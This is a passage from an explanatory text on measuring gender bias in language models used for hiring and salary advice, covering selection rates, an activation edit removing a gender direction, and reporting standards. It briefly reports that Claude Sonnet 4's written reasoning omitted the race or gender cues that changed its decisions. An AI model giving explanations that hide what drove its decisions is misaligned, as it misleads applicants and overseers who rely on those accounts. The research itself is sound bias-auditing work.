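| Claude 3 Haiku, Gao and colleagues | About 22% | About 28% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, a strict prompt from Karvonen and Marks | 6.3% | 12.6% | 50% |

The gaps in the last two rows are about the same size in percentage points, but GPT-4o selected twice as many women as men (28 versus 14). A report should therefore give both selection rates as well as the difference between them. The GPT-4o ratio is imprecise because the counts are small, and the other prompts gave smaller ratios than the strict prompt.

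Equal rates in a matched pair would not guarantee equal outcomes for real applicants either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the original applications, the relative selection rates of women and men changed little. The remaining text still contained clues to gender, as did the résumés and recommendation letters discussed earlier, so a model could ignore names and still treat women and men differently.

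### Editing the model's representation of gender

All of these experiments change the text and observe the answer. Karvonen and Marks also changed what happens inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can treat the list as a point in space, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. The method has four steps:

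1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about women and men, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction **u** along which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint b between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to b along **u**, and leave the rest of it unchanged.

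In symbols, an activation **v** becomes

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**.

If women average 3 and men average 7 along this direction, b is 5. Activations at 6.4 and 2.8 both move to 5, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every token and in every layer.

The table gives the gender gap in percentage points for the four models that were edited, averaged over four instructions telling the models to avoid bias. A positive gap means the model favoured women.

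| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.9 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | +6.8 | +2.4 |

The clearest result is for Mistral, whose gap fell by almost two-thirds. The other models' gaps were small to begin with. With about 222 answers for each gender, one changed decision moves the gap by nearly half a point, so some of these reductions reflect changed decisions on only a few résumés. Under one of the four instructions, the gap for Gemma 3 12B grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the edit, which the averages don't show.

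This experiment provides evidence that changing the prompt can't. The résumé is the same with and without the edit, so a smaller gap must come from the change inside the model. The experiment also tests a possible cause of the gap instead of relying on the model's explanation, which may omit that cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

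However, the edit can also remove signals bundled with gender. The direction comes from the average difference between texts about women and texts about men. If the women's names in those texts also sound younger, part of the direction may represent age, and the edit removes that too. Even if the direction represents gender alone, a model may infer from an applicant's gender that she works in a lower-paid specialty, and removing gender would also remove that inference. The edit therefore can't separate the effect of believed gender from the effects of other beliefs that follow from it.

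Karvonen and Marks report a result that limits the first concern, though only for race. When they signaled race with college alumni networks instead of names, a direction learned from separate texts with names still reduced the racial gap. The direction must therefore have captured something that names and colleges have in common. They acknowledge that colleges also signal prestige and region, and they did not run the equivalent test for gender.

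Another limitation is that they edited race and gender at the same time, so the effect on the gender gap might not come only from the gender direction. The edit also raised the share of applicants that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 54 to 67 percent, which could change a gap by itself. Three additional tests would make the evidence for gender stronger:

- Edit the gender direction alone.
- Edit an unrelated direction by a similar amount, to see how much the gap changes anyway.
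- Learn the direction from the words "woman" and "man", then test it on résumés that signal gender only through names. If the gap closes, the peculiarities of particular names are an unlikely explanation.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge a claim of bias only if the researchers report how they produced the number. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences, published between 2023 and early 2025. Gender was the most common personal attribute, appearing in 25 studies. Many of the 63 studies left out basic information. 43 percent described their target population only as people in general, and 65 percent did not discuss whether their personas were representative. In 60 percent, the whole interaction was artificial and unlikely to resemble ordinary use. The search covered only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so these figures may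 not apply to résumé experiments.

The checklist by Batzner and colleagues covers the task, the population, the source of the personas, realism, reproducibility and generalizability. These apply to any persona study. A gender comparison needs more items, including the exact gender cue, what else the cue might convey and the size of the noise. Researchers should also publish every prompt, name and answer. Batzner and colleagues found that 70 percent of studies linked to code, but some of the repositories contained only examples or incomplete scripts.

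The title of Geiger and colleagues' study calls asking an AI for salary advice "a matter of concern". The table applies the expanded list to that claim.

| What to state | In the salary study | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task and population | New graduates negotiating pay at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area | It may not hold for other employers or for experienced workers |
| Cue and position | The user announces "she/her" or "he/him" | Most users don't do this |
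| What else the cue conveys | Both announcements raised the average compared with giving no pronouns | The announcement has an effect besides indicating gender |
| Models and versions | Four versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | Newer models need a new test |
| Profiles and runs | 950 combinations of university and major, 13 runs each per pronoun | Random variation is an unlikely explanation |
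| Size in every condition | $783 to $1,324 less for "she/her"; no significant gap when a hiring manager asked | The position of the persona belongs in the claim |
| Spread of the answers | GPT-4 Turbo's median was the same for both pronouns | The average doesn't describe what a typical user gets |
| Standard for a right answer | Gender should not affect the recommendation | Readers who accept this standard can call the gap unjustified |

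The study provides strong evidence that the answers differed by cue, and a clear reason to consider the difference unjustified. The evidence that inferred gender caused the difference is weaker, because the study tested only pronouns, and announcing pronouns had its own effect. The evidence about ordinary use is weaker still.

A more exact claim would be that, when new graduates asked about a job at Google, four versions of ChatGPT recommended on average $783 to $1,324 less to those who gave their pronouns as "she/her" than to those who gave "he/him". That is a reasonable cause for concern about these models, but it doesn't show how much less, if anything, ChatGPT would recommend to a woman who asks about a different job and never mentions her pronouns.
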